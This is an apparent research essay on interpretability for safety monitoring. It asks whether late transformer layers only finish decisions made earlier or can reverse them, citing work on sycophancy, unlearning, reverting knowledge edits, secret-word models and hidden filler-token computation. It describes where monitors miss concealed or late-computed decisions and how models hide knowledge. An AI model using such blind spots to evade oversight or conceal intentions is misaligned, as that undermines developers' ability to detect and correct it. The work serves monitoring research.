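Some of the content looks like the kind of decision or assessment that matters for monitoring. In one test, Sonnet saw a series of choices between A and B, learned that the last one had made it happy or sad, and had to choose again. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed "repeat" if the choice had made it happy and "switch" if it had made it sad, and swapping the two plans reversed the model's next choice. In another test, a user mentioned having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and added that the pain was gone. Before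 the user had asked anything, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" 58% of the way through the model's layers. A monitor there could have detected the assessment before the model began to reply.

### Avoiding a word and saying it

The most direct evidence that decisions and words depend on different depths comes from a test in which the model had to avoid a word. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply something without naming it. For example, one described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and they asked the model to name either the country or a different one. They kept the 63 items on which the model did both reliably.

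For each item, they removed the J-lens vector of the implied concept, here "France", at one of two depths. Removing it between 75% and 92% of depth made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Removing it between 38% and 54% hardly affected how well the model named France when asked, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing a different concept of the same kind, by the same amount, had a much smaller effect.

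The model apparently needs to represent "France" early in the workspace to hold the word back, and late in the workspace to say it. This fits the idea that a model decides what to avoid in its middle layers and carries out that decision later. But both sets of layers lie inside the workspace, so the experiment doesn't test the motor layers. It also shows that a change in the last quarter of the model can stop it from saying a word. A late layer that suppressed the representation of "France" by itself would presumably have the same effect as the researchers' edit.

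### Skipping layers in Llama and Qwen

Csordás and colleagues asked whether later layers build on what earlier layers computed. Most of their experiments used the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. They ran each prompt normally and then again with one layer skipped, so that the stream passed it unchanged. If layer l adds F_l in the normal run and F̄_l when the model skips an earlier layer s, then

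effect of s on l = ‖F_l − F̄_l‖ / ‖F_l‖

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. At 0, layer l does the same thing with or without layer s. At 1, its contribution changes by as much as its own length. The researchers recorded the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, because a late layer might do important work only on rare occasions.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers did. The effect on later layers was much smaller when the skipped layer was in the second half, but the effect on the current prediction was about as large. The second-half layers therefore matter, but they mostly work independently of each other. Each seems to adjust the prediction using information already in the residual stream.

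They then skipped a layer only at tokens before a certain point and measured the effect on the tokens after that point. Layers in the second half, except for a few at the very top, had almost no effect on those later tokens. This is the study's best support for the finishing view, because a decision that governs a whole reply has to influence later tokens. The post-trained version of the model showed the same contrast, although every layer had somewhat more influence on later predictions.

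Other measurements changed at about the same depth. Up to the middle of the model, layers' outputs mostly opposed what was already in the residual stream, which suggests that the layers were erasing some of it. Later layers mostly reinforced what was there. The logit lens's prediction also began to approach the model's final prediction around the middle.

If later layers did extra reasoning when a problem required it, harder problems should shift the work deeper. To test this, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e_l:

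depth score = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems, or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. Another experiment replaced individual tokens' vectors with an uninformative average at different depths. In a simple sum, replacing any of the numbers affected the output until about the middle of the network, but not after that. If the model had worked through the sum in order, it would still have needed the last number in layers where it no longer needed the first.

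The Qwen 3 models showed the same pattern less strongly. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly used each other's results, and the model began combining information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64, later than in most of the other models. Its late layers still had less effect on later tokens.

The finding about difficulty also conflicts with a result from Claude. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate value 21 ranked first in the lens readout at about 71% of depth, 42 ranked first about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. Activation patching placed the steps at the same depths. In this case, a longer calculation did push the answer deeper, so a monitor at layer 60 of 80 might have detected the 21 but not the 49. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same model, so the difference could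 come from the models or the methods. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra can solve much longer problems without written working than earlier models could, so I would not assume that the Llama result still holds for the newest models.

### Effective depth

The layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B also add less to the stream, relative to its length, than those in the first half. Some decline is inevitable, because the stream gets longer as layers add to it. If every layer added an equally long vector at right angles to everything before it, layer 10's contribution would be a third as long as the stream it joined, and layer 65's would be an eighth. A small relative contribution is therefore an unreliable sign that a layer does nothing. However, this smooth decline doesn't explain the sharp drop that Csordás and colleagues found near the middle, or the rise in contributions over the last few layers.

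The same problem affects attempts to express how much depth a model uses as a single number. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define one such number for a model with L layers. They compare the stream's contents at every pair of layers on a scale from 0 to 1, and write ρ(k) for the average similarity of layers that are k apart. The effective depth is then

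D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

with the sum running from k = 1 to L − 1. If the contents had nothing in common from one layer to the next, D would equal L. If they never changed, D would be 1.

Real streams accumulate what the layers write, which keeps D low whatever the layers do. If all 80 layers write equal amounts of unrelated information, the stream at layer 80 still contains everything from layer 40, so the similarity between the two is 0.5. Between layers 79 and 80 it is 0.99. The similarities across all pairs of layers give D = 2L/(L + 1), which is 1.98 for 80 layers. Every layer can therefore contribute something new even when the effective depth is below 2.

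Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen models, and fifteen fell below even this reference value, by 20% to 44%. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 1.5, although it has 32 layers. Most of the shortfall arose because different layers' updates resembled each other, which fits the finding that Llama's second half mainly reinforces what is already there. The researchers explicitly reject the conclusion that the models waste their remaining layers. The measure is also limited for monitoring because it averages the vectors over each passage and then compares layers across 10,000 passages, so a layer that reversed the outcome at one token of one prompt would hardly affect it.

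### What the view implies for monitors

The finishing view leads to an argument about monitoring that does not rely on any particular lens. A layer can only use what is already in the residual stream, so for a decision to influence several later circuits, an earlier layer must have written it there.

Attention limits how late a widely used decision can appear. In an 80-layer model, attention at layer 70 reads other tokens' streams as they stood after layer 69. Fifty layers can therefore directly read, at later tokens, what layer 30 writes at one token, but only layers 79 and 80 can read what layer 78 writes. If a model has decided to mislead a user about a failed test, that decision affects which results it mentions and how it words them, perhaps over several paragraphs. The model could work out the deception again in the last two layers at every token, but it would have very few steps of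 computation in which to do so. It would be far easier to form the decision once in the middle layers and reuse it at later layers and tokens. This would also help explain why the deception probes of Boxo and colleagues worked best in the middle layers.

The argument is convincing for decisions that take several steps to reach and have many uses, but weaker for simple rules. A single attention head in a late layer could detect a particular word in the prompt and then lower the score of the token that starts a refusal, without any other part of the model needing that information.

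Such a choice can still have large consequences, because the token it changes becomes part of the input on the next run. A monitor that runs on every generated token, rather than only on the prompt, would then have another chance to detect it.

### Objections to the evidence

The J-lens mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black", and both readings and swaps became less reliable as concepts took up more tokens. They built a version for longer words, but it tended to jump ahead to the answer. The J-lens vectors, used about 25 at a time, never account for more than 10% of the stream's variance.

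Some behaviour bypasses this part. When Sonnet continued a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" did not change the language it wrote in, although the same swap changed its answer when the researchers asked it to name the passage's language. The model also broke lines at the right length without any number appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a bad habit might become automatic in the same way if training reinforced it enough, and they do not claim that the J-lens is sufficient for monitoring.

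But content that the J-lens misses may still have formed before the late layers. In one test on a past-tense sentence, the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens's ranking, yet a linear probe for tense activated strongly, even after the researchers had removed the probe's J-lens component. An ordinary probe in the middle layers can therefore catch some of what the J-lens misses. These failures are a stronger reason not to use the J-lens as the only monitor than to reject the view that late layers only finish a decision already made.

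How the lens works also explains part of the motor band. Near the end of the model, the Jacobian has little left to approximate, so J approaches the identity and the lens has to agree with the model's output. The next token must therefore dominate the lens's readout eventually, but this doesn't determine where the change begins or how abrupt it is. However, the researchers built their standard lens for Sonnet to the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. They suspect that the last layer specialises in adjusting the prediction, which would fit the confidence neurons found in other models.

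A ranked list can also make the change look more complete than it is. When "edly" replaces "orange" at the top, "orange" may still be in the stream with a lower score. The switch shows what dominates the output at that depth, but the model may still be processing the concept.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the two neuroscientists who helped develop the version of workspace theory behind it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they call the finding a landmark but doubt parts of the comparison with the brain. They write that the study had not fully shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The researchers then added the experiment with blended countries, which partly addresses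 this objection. Dehaene and Naccache also note that 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items people can hold in mind, and that a transformer lacks the brain's sustained feedback loops. These objections barely affect the claim about depth, because content can form in the middle of a network whether or not the network resembles a brain. The commentary also includes an independent replication of some of the results on an open model, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

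An informal attempt on GPT-2 was less successful. The J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. That alone is not surprising, since the J-lens was also the worst of three lenses at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5, yet the best at finding intermediate steps. But on GPT-2 the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which is more concerning because it should be good at that. These models are tiny by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on them, so the result mainly suggests caution about assuming that every model has a workspace the J-lens can read.

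The evidence for the finishing view is weakest for rare behaviour. Csordás and colleagues used the largest effect instead of the average to avoid missing such behaviour, but they tested only ten maths problems. If a late layer reversed a refusal on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of ten would have about a 0.1% chance of including such a prompt. The 1,000 prompts used for the J-lens would probably not include one either, and if they did, averaging would almost erase its effect. A layer that performed the conditional deletion Elhage and colleagues suggested could look like a finishing layer in every test described here, and an attacker could search for the prompts that trigger it.

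## The view that late layers can change the decision

The opposing view is that a model can favour one answer through most of its layers but output another because late layers reverse the decision. The architecture allows this. In the running example, a large enough contribution from the last layer changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

There is also reason to expect training to produce such layers, because post-training mostly rewards or penalises what a model outputs, whatever its middle layers contain. If a developer wants a model to stop giving a certain answer, training could change how the model computes the answer, but that might disturb everything else that relies on the same computation. Training could instead leave that computation alone and lower the answer's score just before the end, much as a suppression neuron does. The second change is smaller, and if training often makes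 it, the middle layers will continue to represent things that the model never outputs. The same reasoning would apply to refusals.

The evidence for this view comes from models that agree with a user's mistake, models trained to forget or replace a fact, and models that hide a word or a calculation. Late layers reverse a decision only if the earlier layers favour one answer and the late layers then replace it with another, so a late difference between two runs isn't enough to show a reversal.

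### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, most of them with 7 to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark that covers 57 subjects. In one version of each prompt, the user stated a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. The rate was almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

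To see where the opinion took effect, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and compared the scores of the four options. Their decision score for an option x is

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

where l_x is the option's logit under the lens, and l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four logits. The leading option always scores 1 and the last one 0.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear advantage in the first ten layers. Results for the prompts with and without the user's opinion diverged between layers 16 and 19. The correct answer rose when the opinion was absent, while the user's answer rose when it was present and was dominant by about layer 19. Wang and colleagues also compared the lens's full predictions for the two prompts and report that the difference peaked around layer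 23. They conclude that the opinion first shifts the model's preference and then changes its representations more deeply, which they describe as an override of learned knowledge.

Layers 19 and 23 are 59% and 72% of the way through the model, so neither is in the last quarter. The word "override" is also doubtful, because it implies that the correct answer was ahead and then lost. In the researchers' curves, the correct answer didn't gain a strong lead at any layer when the opinion was in the prompt. It may still have been present in a form that the lens can't decode, but the curves show a preference that failed to develop rather than one that a later layer reversed.

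Both measures also have weaknesses. The decision score depends on the relative spacing of the logits and not on their size, so logits of 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7 give the same scores as 20, 19, 18 and 17. The second measure may peak late simply because predictions under the logit lens tend to stay vague until late in the network, as they did in Mistral-7B. Two vague predictions cannot differ much, so the difference between them will tend to grow late even if its cause lies much earlier.

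Wang and colleagues then tested for causation with activation patching. They patched the layer where the divergence was largest, which for Llama was layer 32, the last one, though elsewhere they put the peak around layer 23. Moving the activation from the run without a user opinion into the run with one reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. But only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after layer 32, so replacing the vector there more or less replaces the output. The swap would therefore have worked regardless of which layer the model had settled on its answer in.

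A more informative test patches many layers in turn. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) did this on the same Llama model. They used 400 MMLU humanities questions for which the model normally gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8. When they added arguments for the same wrong answer from three other language models, the model got about 76% of the questions wrong. They then took the vector just before the answer from a run without the arguments and inserted it into the run with them, at different layers. The table shows how much of the correct answer's lost probability this restored.

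| Layer where the ordinary vector went in | Share of depth | Lost probability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | 31% to 38% | About none |
| 14 | 44% | 38% |
| 16 | 50% | 87% |
| 18 or later | 56% or more | 97% |

After the swap, the other models' arguments are still in the prompt, and later layers can still attend to them. When the ordinary vector goes in at layer 12, the layers above it do attend to them, and the model gets the question wrong again. When it goes in at layer 18, the remaining 14 layers hardly affect the answer, so in this experiment the upper layers did not overturn a correct answer even with three wrong arguments in the prompt. The switch to a wrong answer happened in layers 14 to 18, through the attention blocks, and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern at the same layers.

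Kumarappan and Mujoo treat pressure from other models and a single user's opinion as different phenomena, and they may be right. One user insisting on the wrong answer made the model fail on 44% of the questions, far fewer than under pressure from the three models. But the logit lens gave similar results in the two studies. The wrong answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 under pressure from other models, and the user's opinion became dominant at about layer 19. The two papers differ more on which layers count as late than on where the change happens.

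Another of their experiments suggests that the correct answer did not stay intact inside the model when it gave the wrong one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a layer's activations into many features that people can often interpret, and reset the 100 features at layer 19 that the pressure had changed most. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 21.9 percentage points, but that of the correct answer rose by only 3.5, and the rest went to the other two wrong options. If the correct answer had been intact and only suppressed by the pressure, the reset should have raised its probability more. The reset was partial, though, so this is weak evidence.

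The results also count against the idea that post-training adds sycophancy as a late-layer correction. Base models from four families were also sycophantic under the same pressure, and in 10 of 12 comparisons they were sycophantic at least as often as their post-trained versions.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) also traced sycophancy to the middle of the network. They studied models that answer correctly and then back down when the user asks "are you sure?". In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, a linear probe at layer 15 was 99.6% accurate at detecting whether the model backed down. The labelled examples seem to have included the model's second reply, so the probe may partly have detected an apology that was already in the text. But changing the activity of a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, also made the models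 back down less often. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned fell from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma.

A monitor's position therefore matters a great deal for sycophancy, although the last layers seem to matter little. The monitor in the opening example is like one at layer 9 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the pressure has not yet affected the answer. A monitor at layer 18 would read the answer after almost all of the change has happened.

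### Knowledge that survives unlearning

The evidence for late suppression is stronger in unlearning. Developers sometimes want to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private data or information that would help someone build a weapon. Retraining the model without that material is expensive, so they usually fine-tune it to stop revealing the information.

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) examines what this fine-tuning changes. It studies the MLP neurons' output vectors separately from how strongly those neurons fire. Earlier research suggests that the output vectors store much of a model's factual knowledge, so fine-tuning could erase a fact by changing the vectors, or hide it by changing how strongly the neurons fire.

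The researchers trained LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, which both have 32 layers, to forget well-known concepts such as Harry Potter. They then restored one ingredient at a time from the original model, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the output returned to normal:

recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

The error is the average squared difference between the model's logits and the original model's, so a recovery of 1 would mean that the unlearning no longer affected the output.

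Restoring the output vectors gave a recovery below 0.001 at every layer, while restoring how strongly the MLP neurons fired in the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more. In a stricter test, Hong and colleagues kept the other components at their unlearned values even in later layers. Restoring the firing strengths in the last three layers still gave 0.8 or more, while restoring attention gave only about 0.08 in LLaMA and 0.2 in OLMo.

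The result for the output vectors would prove little on its own, since restoring a neuron's vector can't help if the neuron no longer fires. But when the neurons fired as before, the unlearned model's own vectors produced nearly the original output, so the fine-tuning had apparently done little damage to the stored knowledge.

It is less certain that the last layers cause the suppression. How strongly a neuron in layer 31 fires depends on its input from the residual stream, so changing the weights of a much earlier layer can change its firing. Hong and colleagues also copied the firing strengths from a run of the original model, which still had access to the answer. Copying them into the last layers therefore partly supplies the answer, as patching the last layer did in the sycophancy experiment. The recovery score also compares logits across the whole vocabulary. Since the last MLPs adjust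 confidence and the logits of common tokens, restoring them could raise the recovery score considerably without bringing back a particular name.

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*. They use the term "cover layers" for layers that mask knowledge without removing it. In one experiment, they varied which groups of layers they trained for unlearning. Training only the groups nearest the output hardly reduced the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to forget. Training the groups whose weights were most sensitive to that material worked much better. This suggests that unlearning requires more than adjusting the last few layers. The late neurons that Hong and colleagues identified may therefore fire differently mainly because their inputs from earlier layers have changed.

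Guo and colleagues also show how much knowledge can survive unlearning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct initially scored 99.3% on four-option questions about the birth years of invented people. After one common unlearning method, it scored 23.5%, about what guessing would give. When the researchers then retrained it on some of the birth years, it scored 87.2% on the others. The birth years were random, so the model could not have inferred one from another and must still have had them in its weights.

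Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) found parts of the same pattern in several languages. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, they taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B facts about 200 fictional authors, then trained them to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of those authors. The models' internal vectors before and after unlearning were similar through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the later ones.

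Some late divergence is unavoidable, because two models that are about to output different words must differ by the last layer. But another analysis of the same vectors found that, for questions in Chinese, the models from before and after unlearning formed separate clusters by layer 10 of Qwen's 28 layers. The unlearning therefore affected earlier layers too, even if its largest effects were at the end.

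Xiang and colleagues found better evidence for suppression when they reversed the unlearning. They made a second model forget some other authors and recorded how its internal vectors shifted. They then subtracted this shift from the first model's vectors at three consecutive layers while it answered questions about the two forgotten authors. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The shift came from questions about different people, so it could not have supplied the missing facts. The figures are upper limits, because the researchers tuned the strength of the intervention on the test questions. In Qwen, the method worked in the middle layers as well as in later ones.

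### Edited facts that revert

Knowledge editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it, provides perhaps the clearest example of late layers changing an answer, though here they undo the training. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Llama-3-8B model edited to name Donald Trump as the US president instead of Joe Biden. The model completes "The President of the United States is" with the new name, but goes back to the old one if the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

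This happened with every editing method they tested. With AlphaEdit, one of the best, the edited model gave the new answer to all the ordinary prompts, but it gave the old answer 72.5% of the time when the prompt opened with a Wikipedia summary about the old answer. That rate is not typical of all edits, because the researchers kept only test cases in which such a prefix had already caused at least one editing method to fail.

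Xie and colleagues traced the reversal through the 32 layers. In the early layers, at the last token of "United States", the new answer ranked above the old one even with the misleading prefix. The order reversed at the final token of the prompt. When the researchers inserted that token's vector from a run with the prefix into an ordinary run, the old answer overtook the new one, but only in the later layers. The reversal disappeared if they first switched off certain late attention blocks in the run that supplied the vector.

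They then looked for attention heads whose output pointed towards the old answer. The prominent ones were in layers 23 to 31, counting from 0, so nearly all were in the last quarter of the model. For edits made with a method called ROME, switching off the heads that pointed most strongly towards the old answer lowered its average probability from 57.2% to 35.6%. The new answer's average probability rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The late heads therefore caused part of the reversal, but the old answer was still more probable without them.

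These heads may be retrieving the old fact from the model's weights, as Xie and colleagues argue. But all the prefixes mention or describe the old answer, so the heads may also be copying it from the prompt. For monitoring, the source matters less than the timing, because the old name is in the prompt from the start but whether it becomes the answer depends partly on the last quarter of the network. This resembles the simple late rule, carried out by a single attention head, that proponents of the finishing view have trouble ruling out.

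The researchers found similar heads in unlearned models. When they removed the 10% of those heads' output components that contributed most to a supposedly forgotten answer in Llama-3.2-3B, the answer's probability fell from 54% to 29%. So the late layers of the same network can contain both MLP neurons that help withhold an answer and attention heads that help bring it back.

### Models that keep a secret word

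Researchers have also trained models to hide information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that play a game similar to Taboo. Each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "smile", without saying it. The word never appears in the training data or the prompt, so the model has to infer it from example hints. It also learns not to confirm a correct guess.

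Asking for the word directly never worked, and trickier prompts succeeded in only 17.5% of cases. The logit lens did better when applied at layer 32 of 42 to ten responses from each model. Its top prediction was right at least once for 35% of the models, and the word was among its top five predictions at least once for 75%. Another language model given only the hints did best, at 95%. Finding the secret in this game therefore doesn't require access to the activations, and the lens results are more useful as evidence of where the word is.

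In the researchers' example, the probability of "smile" under the lens peaks at about layers 30 to 37. The secret word was often most prominent just after tokens such as "a" and "the", where a noun could naturally come next. The upper layers then replaced it with something else. This is close to what the late-change view predicts, since the lens shows one word for several layers and the model outputs another. But the researchers did not intervene on the upper layers to test whether they suppress the word.

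Layers 30 to 37 are 71% to 88% of the way through the model, so most of them are in the last quarter, although researchers often describe such secrets as readable in the "middle" layers. A monitor using the logit lens halfway through the model might not find the word. A trained probe might find it there, since the word has to influence the hints and a probe doesn't need it to be in the output format, but this experiment did not test that.

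*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) extends the same group's approach to models trained to follow a hidden instruction and to act on the user's gender while denying that they know it. The researchers reason that a model has to represent a secret internally to use it. Reading the activations consistently helped an auditing model guess the secrets. The most effective method overall, however, was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it, which required no access to activations.

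### Calculations behind filler tokens

A model can also hide the steps of a calculation. In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) trained a tiny model with four layers and 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item has several digits, which are added position by position modulo 10. Some training examples included the intermediate steps, and others had a row of dots instead.

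In layers 1 and 2, the logit lens showed numbers from the calculation even when the model produced dots. Dots began to appear in layer 3 and dominated in layer 4. Even then, the number was often the second most likely token, and Bharadwaj could recover the steps by taking the most likely token that was not a dot. He concludes that the model calculates in its early layers and then overwrites the result with filler.

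About half of the training examples contained written steps, so the model had learned two formats. The second-ranked number may be what it would have written in the other format, rather than the trace of a calculation it was using. Bharadwaj did not alter the early numbers to see whether the final answer changed.

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) did run such a test, on models thousands of times larger. In *Reading Between the Dots*, they read the activations of two open Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, across 60 layers. They put filler, a string of dots, numbers or letters, between a question and its answer. This often helped, although neither model had been specially trained to use filler. On short systems of equations, for example, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%.

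In one task, the model had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). The logit lens showed the first number at the first few dots and the second at later dots. The sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got a question wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was not, so the model had recalled both facts but failed to add them.

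To check that the model used this content, Brauer and colleagues chose a simpler task, in which the model adds a given number to one fact. They replaced what attention reads at the dots with the corresponding activations from a question about a different fact. The answer to that other question rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The information at the dots therefore affected the answer, though the model could usually reach the correct one in other ways.

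The researchers also built a method for reading the hidden values without knowing them in advance. It combines logit-lens readings from layers 30 to 60 and passes the 50 strongest tokens to another language model, which guesses what the first model was working on. Depending on the task and the model, the best guesser identified the hidden values 82% to 94% of the time. The conditions were favourable because every hidden value was a number or a name and no model was trying to avoid detection. The researchers expect goals or an intention to deceive to be harder to read. Because the method pools readings from the whole second half of the network, its success rate doesn't show how much a monitor at a single middle layer would recover.

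### Hiding an answer and choosing it late

Suppose layer 40 of an 80-layer model represents the secret word "gold", and layer 75 keeps the output from revealing it. A probe at layer 40 can still find the word. Late suppression makes a mid-layer monitor more valuable, because the monitor reads the content before later layers suppress it. A mismatch between the probe's result and the model's output could also be a sign of concealment.

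The same property means that a monitor will sometimes flag things the model never says. A probe for dangerous chemistry might react to an unlearned model that then answers "I don't know". That is a false alarm if the monitor is only meant to catch harmful replies, but the developer would probably still want to know about it, given how easily retraining brought back the forgotten birthdays.

The monitor is likely to miss a decision only when the model first computes it after the monitored layer. The secret-word models don't appear to do this, because they need the word to compose their hints. DeepSeek's addition comes closer, since a monitor that read the dots at layer 30 might find 74 and 6 but probably not 80. If a model behaved badly only when the total exceeded some threshold, such a monitor could detect both numbers and still fail to predict what the model would do.

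The edited models are the closest example of a real late reversal in this evidence. A probe that read the new president's name at "United States" in an early layer would have predicted the wrong answer. A monitor could flag every prompt that contains the old name, but it would also flag harmless questions about Joe Biden.

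## What can be computed after the monitored layer

The attention heads that pulled the edited models back to an old answer had only a few layers in which to act. The two views of late layers differ first on how much a model could compute in so few layers. A good probe in the middle of the model misses little if late layers can only copy and rescale what is already there, but if they can compute something new, the probe could read its layer perfectly and still predict the wrong behaviour.

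### What the monitored layer already fixes

Taken together, the layer-22 vectors of an 80-layer model fix its logits, which follows from Alain and Bengio's point that later layers add no information about the input. For a text of n tokens,

logits = G(h₂₂(1), h₂₂(2), …, h₂₂(n))

where h₂₂(t) is the vector at position t, and G stands for layers 23 to 80 together with the final normalisation and the unembedding.

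Even one of these vectors holds a lot of information about the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard transformer almost certainly gives every possible prompt a different vector at the last position. Two prompts could share a vector only if the weights took exceptional values, which random initialisation and ordinary training produce with probability zero. The researchers also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. A model cut off at layer 22 is a smaller transformer, so the result should hold there too.

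Nikolaou and colleagues' method for recovering the prompt needs the vectors at all positions. It tries candidate tokens one at a time and runs the model on each until the result matches, so it has to repeat the computation that produced the vectors.

What layer 22 may lack is a verdict, such as whether the model will refuse, in a form that a simple probe can read.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalises the distinction between information that is present and information that a particular reader can use. Its example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. In standard information theory, the messages contain the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For anyone else, they contain almost no usable information until they are decrypted, so decryption creates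 usable information.

Let Y be what the monitor should predict, X the activations it reads, and V the set of probes its designer is willing to use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty, −log p, that any probe in V can achieve when it sees X. H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The amount of usable information at a layer depends on the probe as well as the layer. If V, the set of allowed probes, includes every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information, which processing cannot increase. If V includes only linear probes, processing can increase usable information, so a linear probe can extract information from a late layer that it could not extract from an earlier one.

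### Two readable facts and an unreadable verdict

Suppose a model manages documents for two companies and shares a document only with employees of the company that owns it. Let a be +1 if the user works for the first company and −1 if the user works for the second. Let b be +1 if the first company owns the document and −1 if the second does. The model shares the document when a and b match, which is when ab = +1. This is the exclusive-or problem, a standard example of what linear classifiers can't learn.

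Assume that layer 22 holds a and b as two separate numbers and that all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe can read either fact perfectly, but to predict whether the model will share, it must use a score of the form w₁a + w₂b + c. These scores add up to 2c over the two cases in which the model shares, and also over the two in which it refuses. Changing the weights to raise the score in one sharing case therefore lowers it equally in the other. Because the penalty for a confident mistake is larger than the reward for a confident success, the best probe sets both weights to zero and always predicts 50%. The penalty is one bit with or without the activations, so the usable information is zero.

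The next layer can compute the verdict with two neurons. Each uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

ab = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1

| a (user) | b (owner) | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(−a − b) | Sum minus 1 | Model's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 | Shares |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Refuses |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Refuses |
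| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 | Shares |

A linear probe can extract no information about the verdict after layer 22, but after layer 23 it can extract the full bit. The designer could also leave the monitor at layer 22 and give the probe two such neurons of its own. That works only if the training examples cover all four combinations or the designer already knows that the verdict depends on the match.

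The example is close to a worst case. A probe that raises the alarm only when a + b is greater than 1 would still catch one of the two cases where a and b have the same sign, without false alarms, although ordinary training would not find that rule. A real layer also contains thousands of other numbers, and a linear probe can use any of them that track ab. Many conditions worth monitoring are also simpler. For example, if a model misbehaved only when a and b were both +1, the a + b rule would catch every case.

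### How many steps remain

A verdict that takes one layer to compute could appear at almost any layer above the monitor, but a longer calculation has fewer layers where it could start. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines a transformer as a chain of functions, each of which takes only the vectors from the previous layer. Every route from the monitored layer m to the output therefore passes once through each layer above m, whichever token positions it visits. In a model with L layers, at most L − m layers of step-by-step computation remain after the monitor. A monitor at layer 22 of 80 leaves 58 layers, and one at layer 60 leaves 20.

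A longer text does not add sequential steps to these routes. At layer 61, the model can process different parts of a problem at a thousand positions in parallel, but no position can use another's result before layer 62. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how, as a result, a model sometimes has to recompute at a later token what it already computed at an earlier one, because the earlier computation happened at too high a layer. The filler tokens that helped DeepSeek with equations allowed more parallel computation but did not lengthen the chain of sequential steps.

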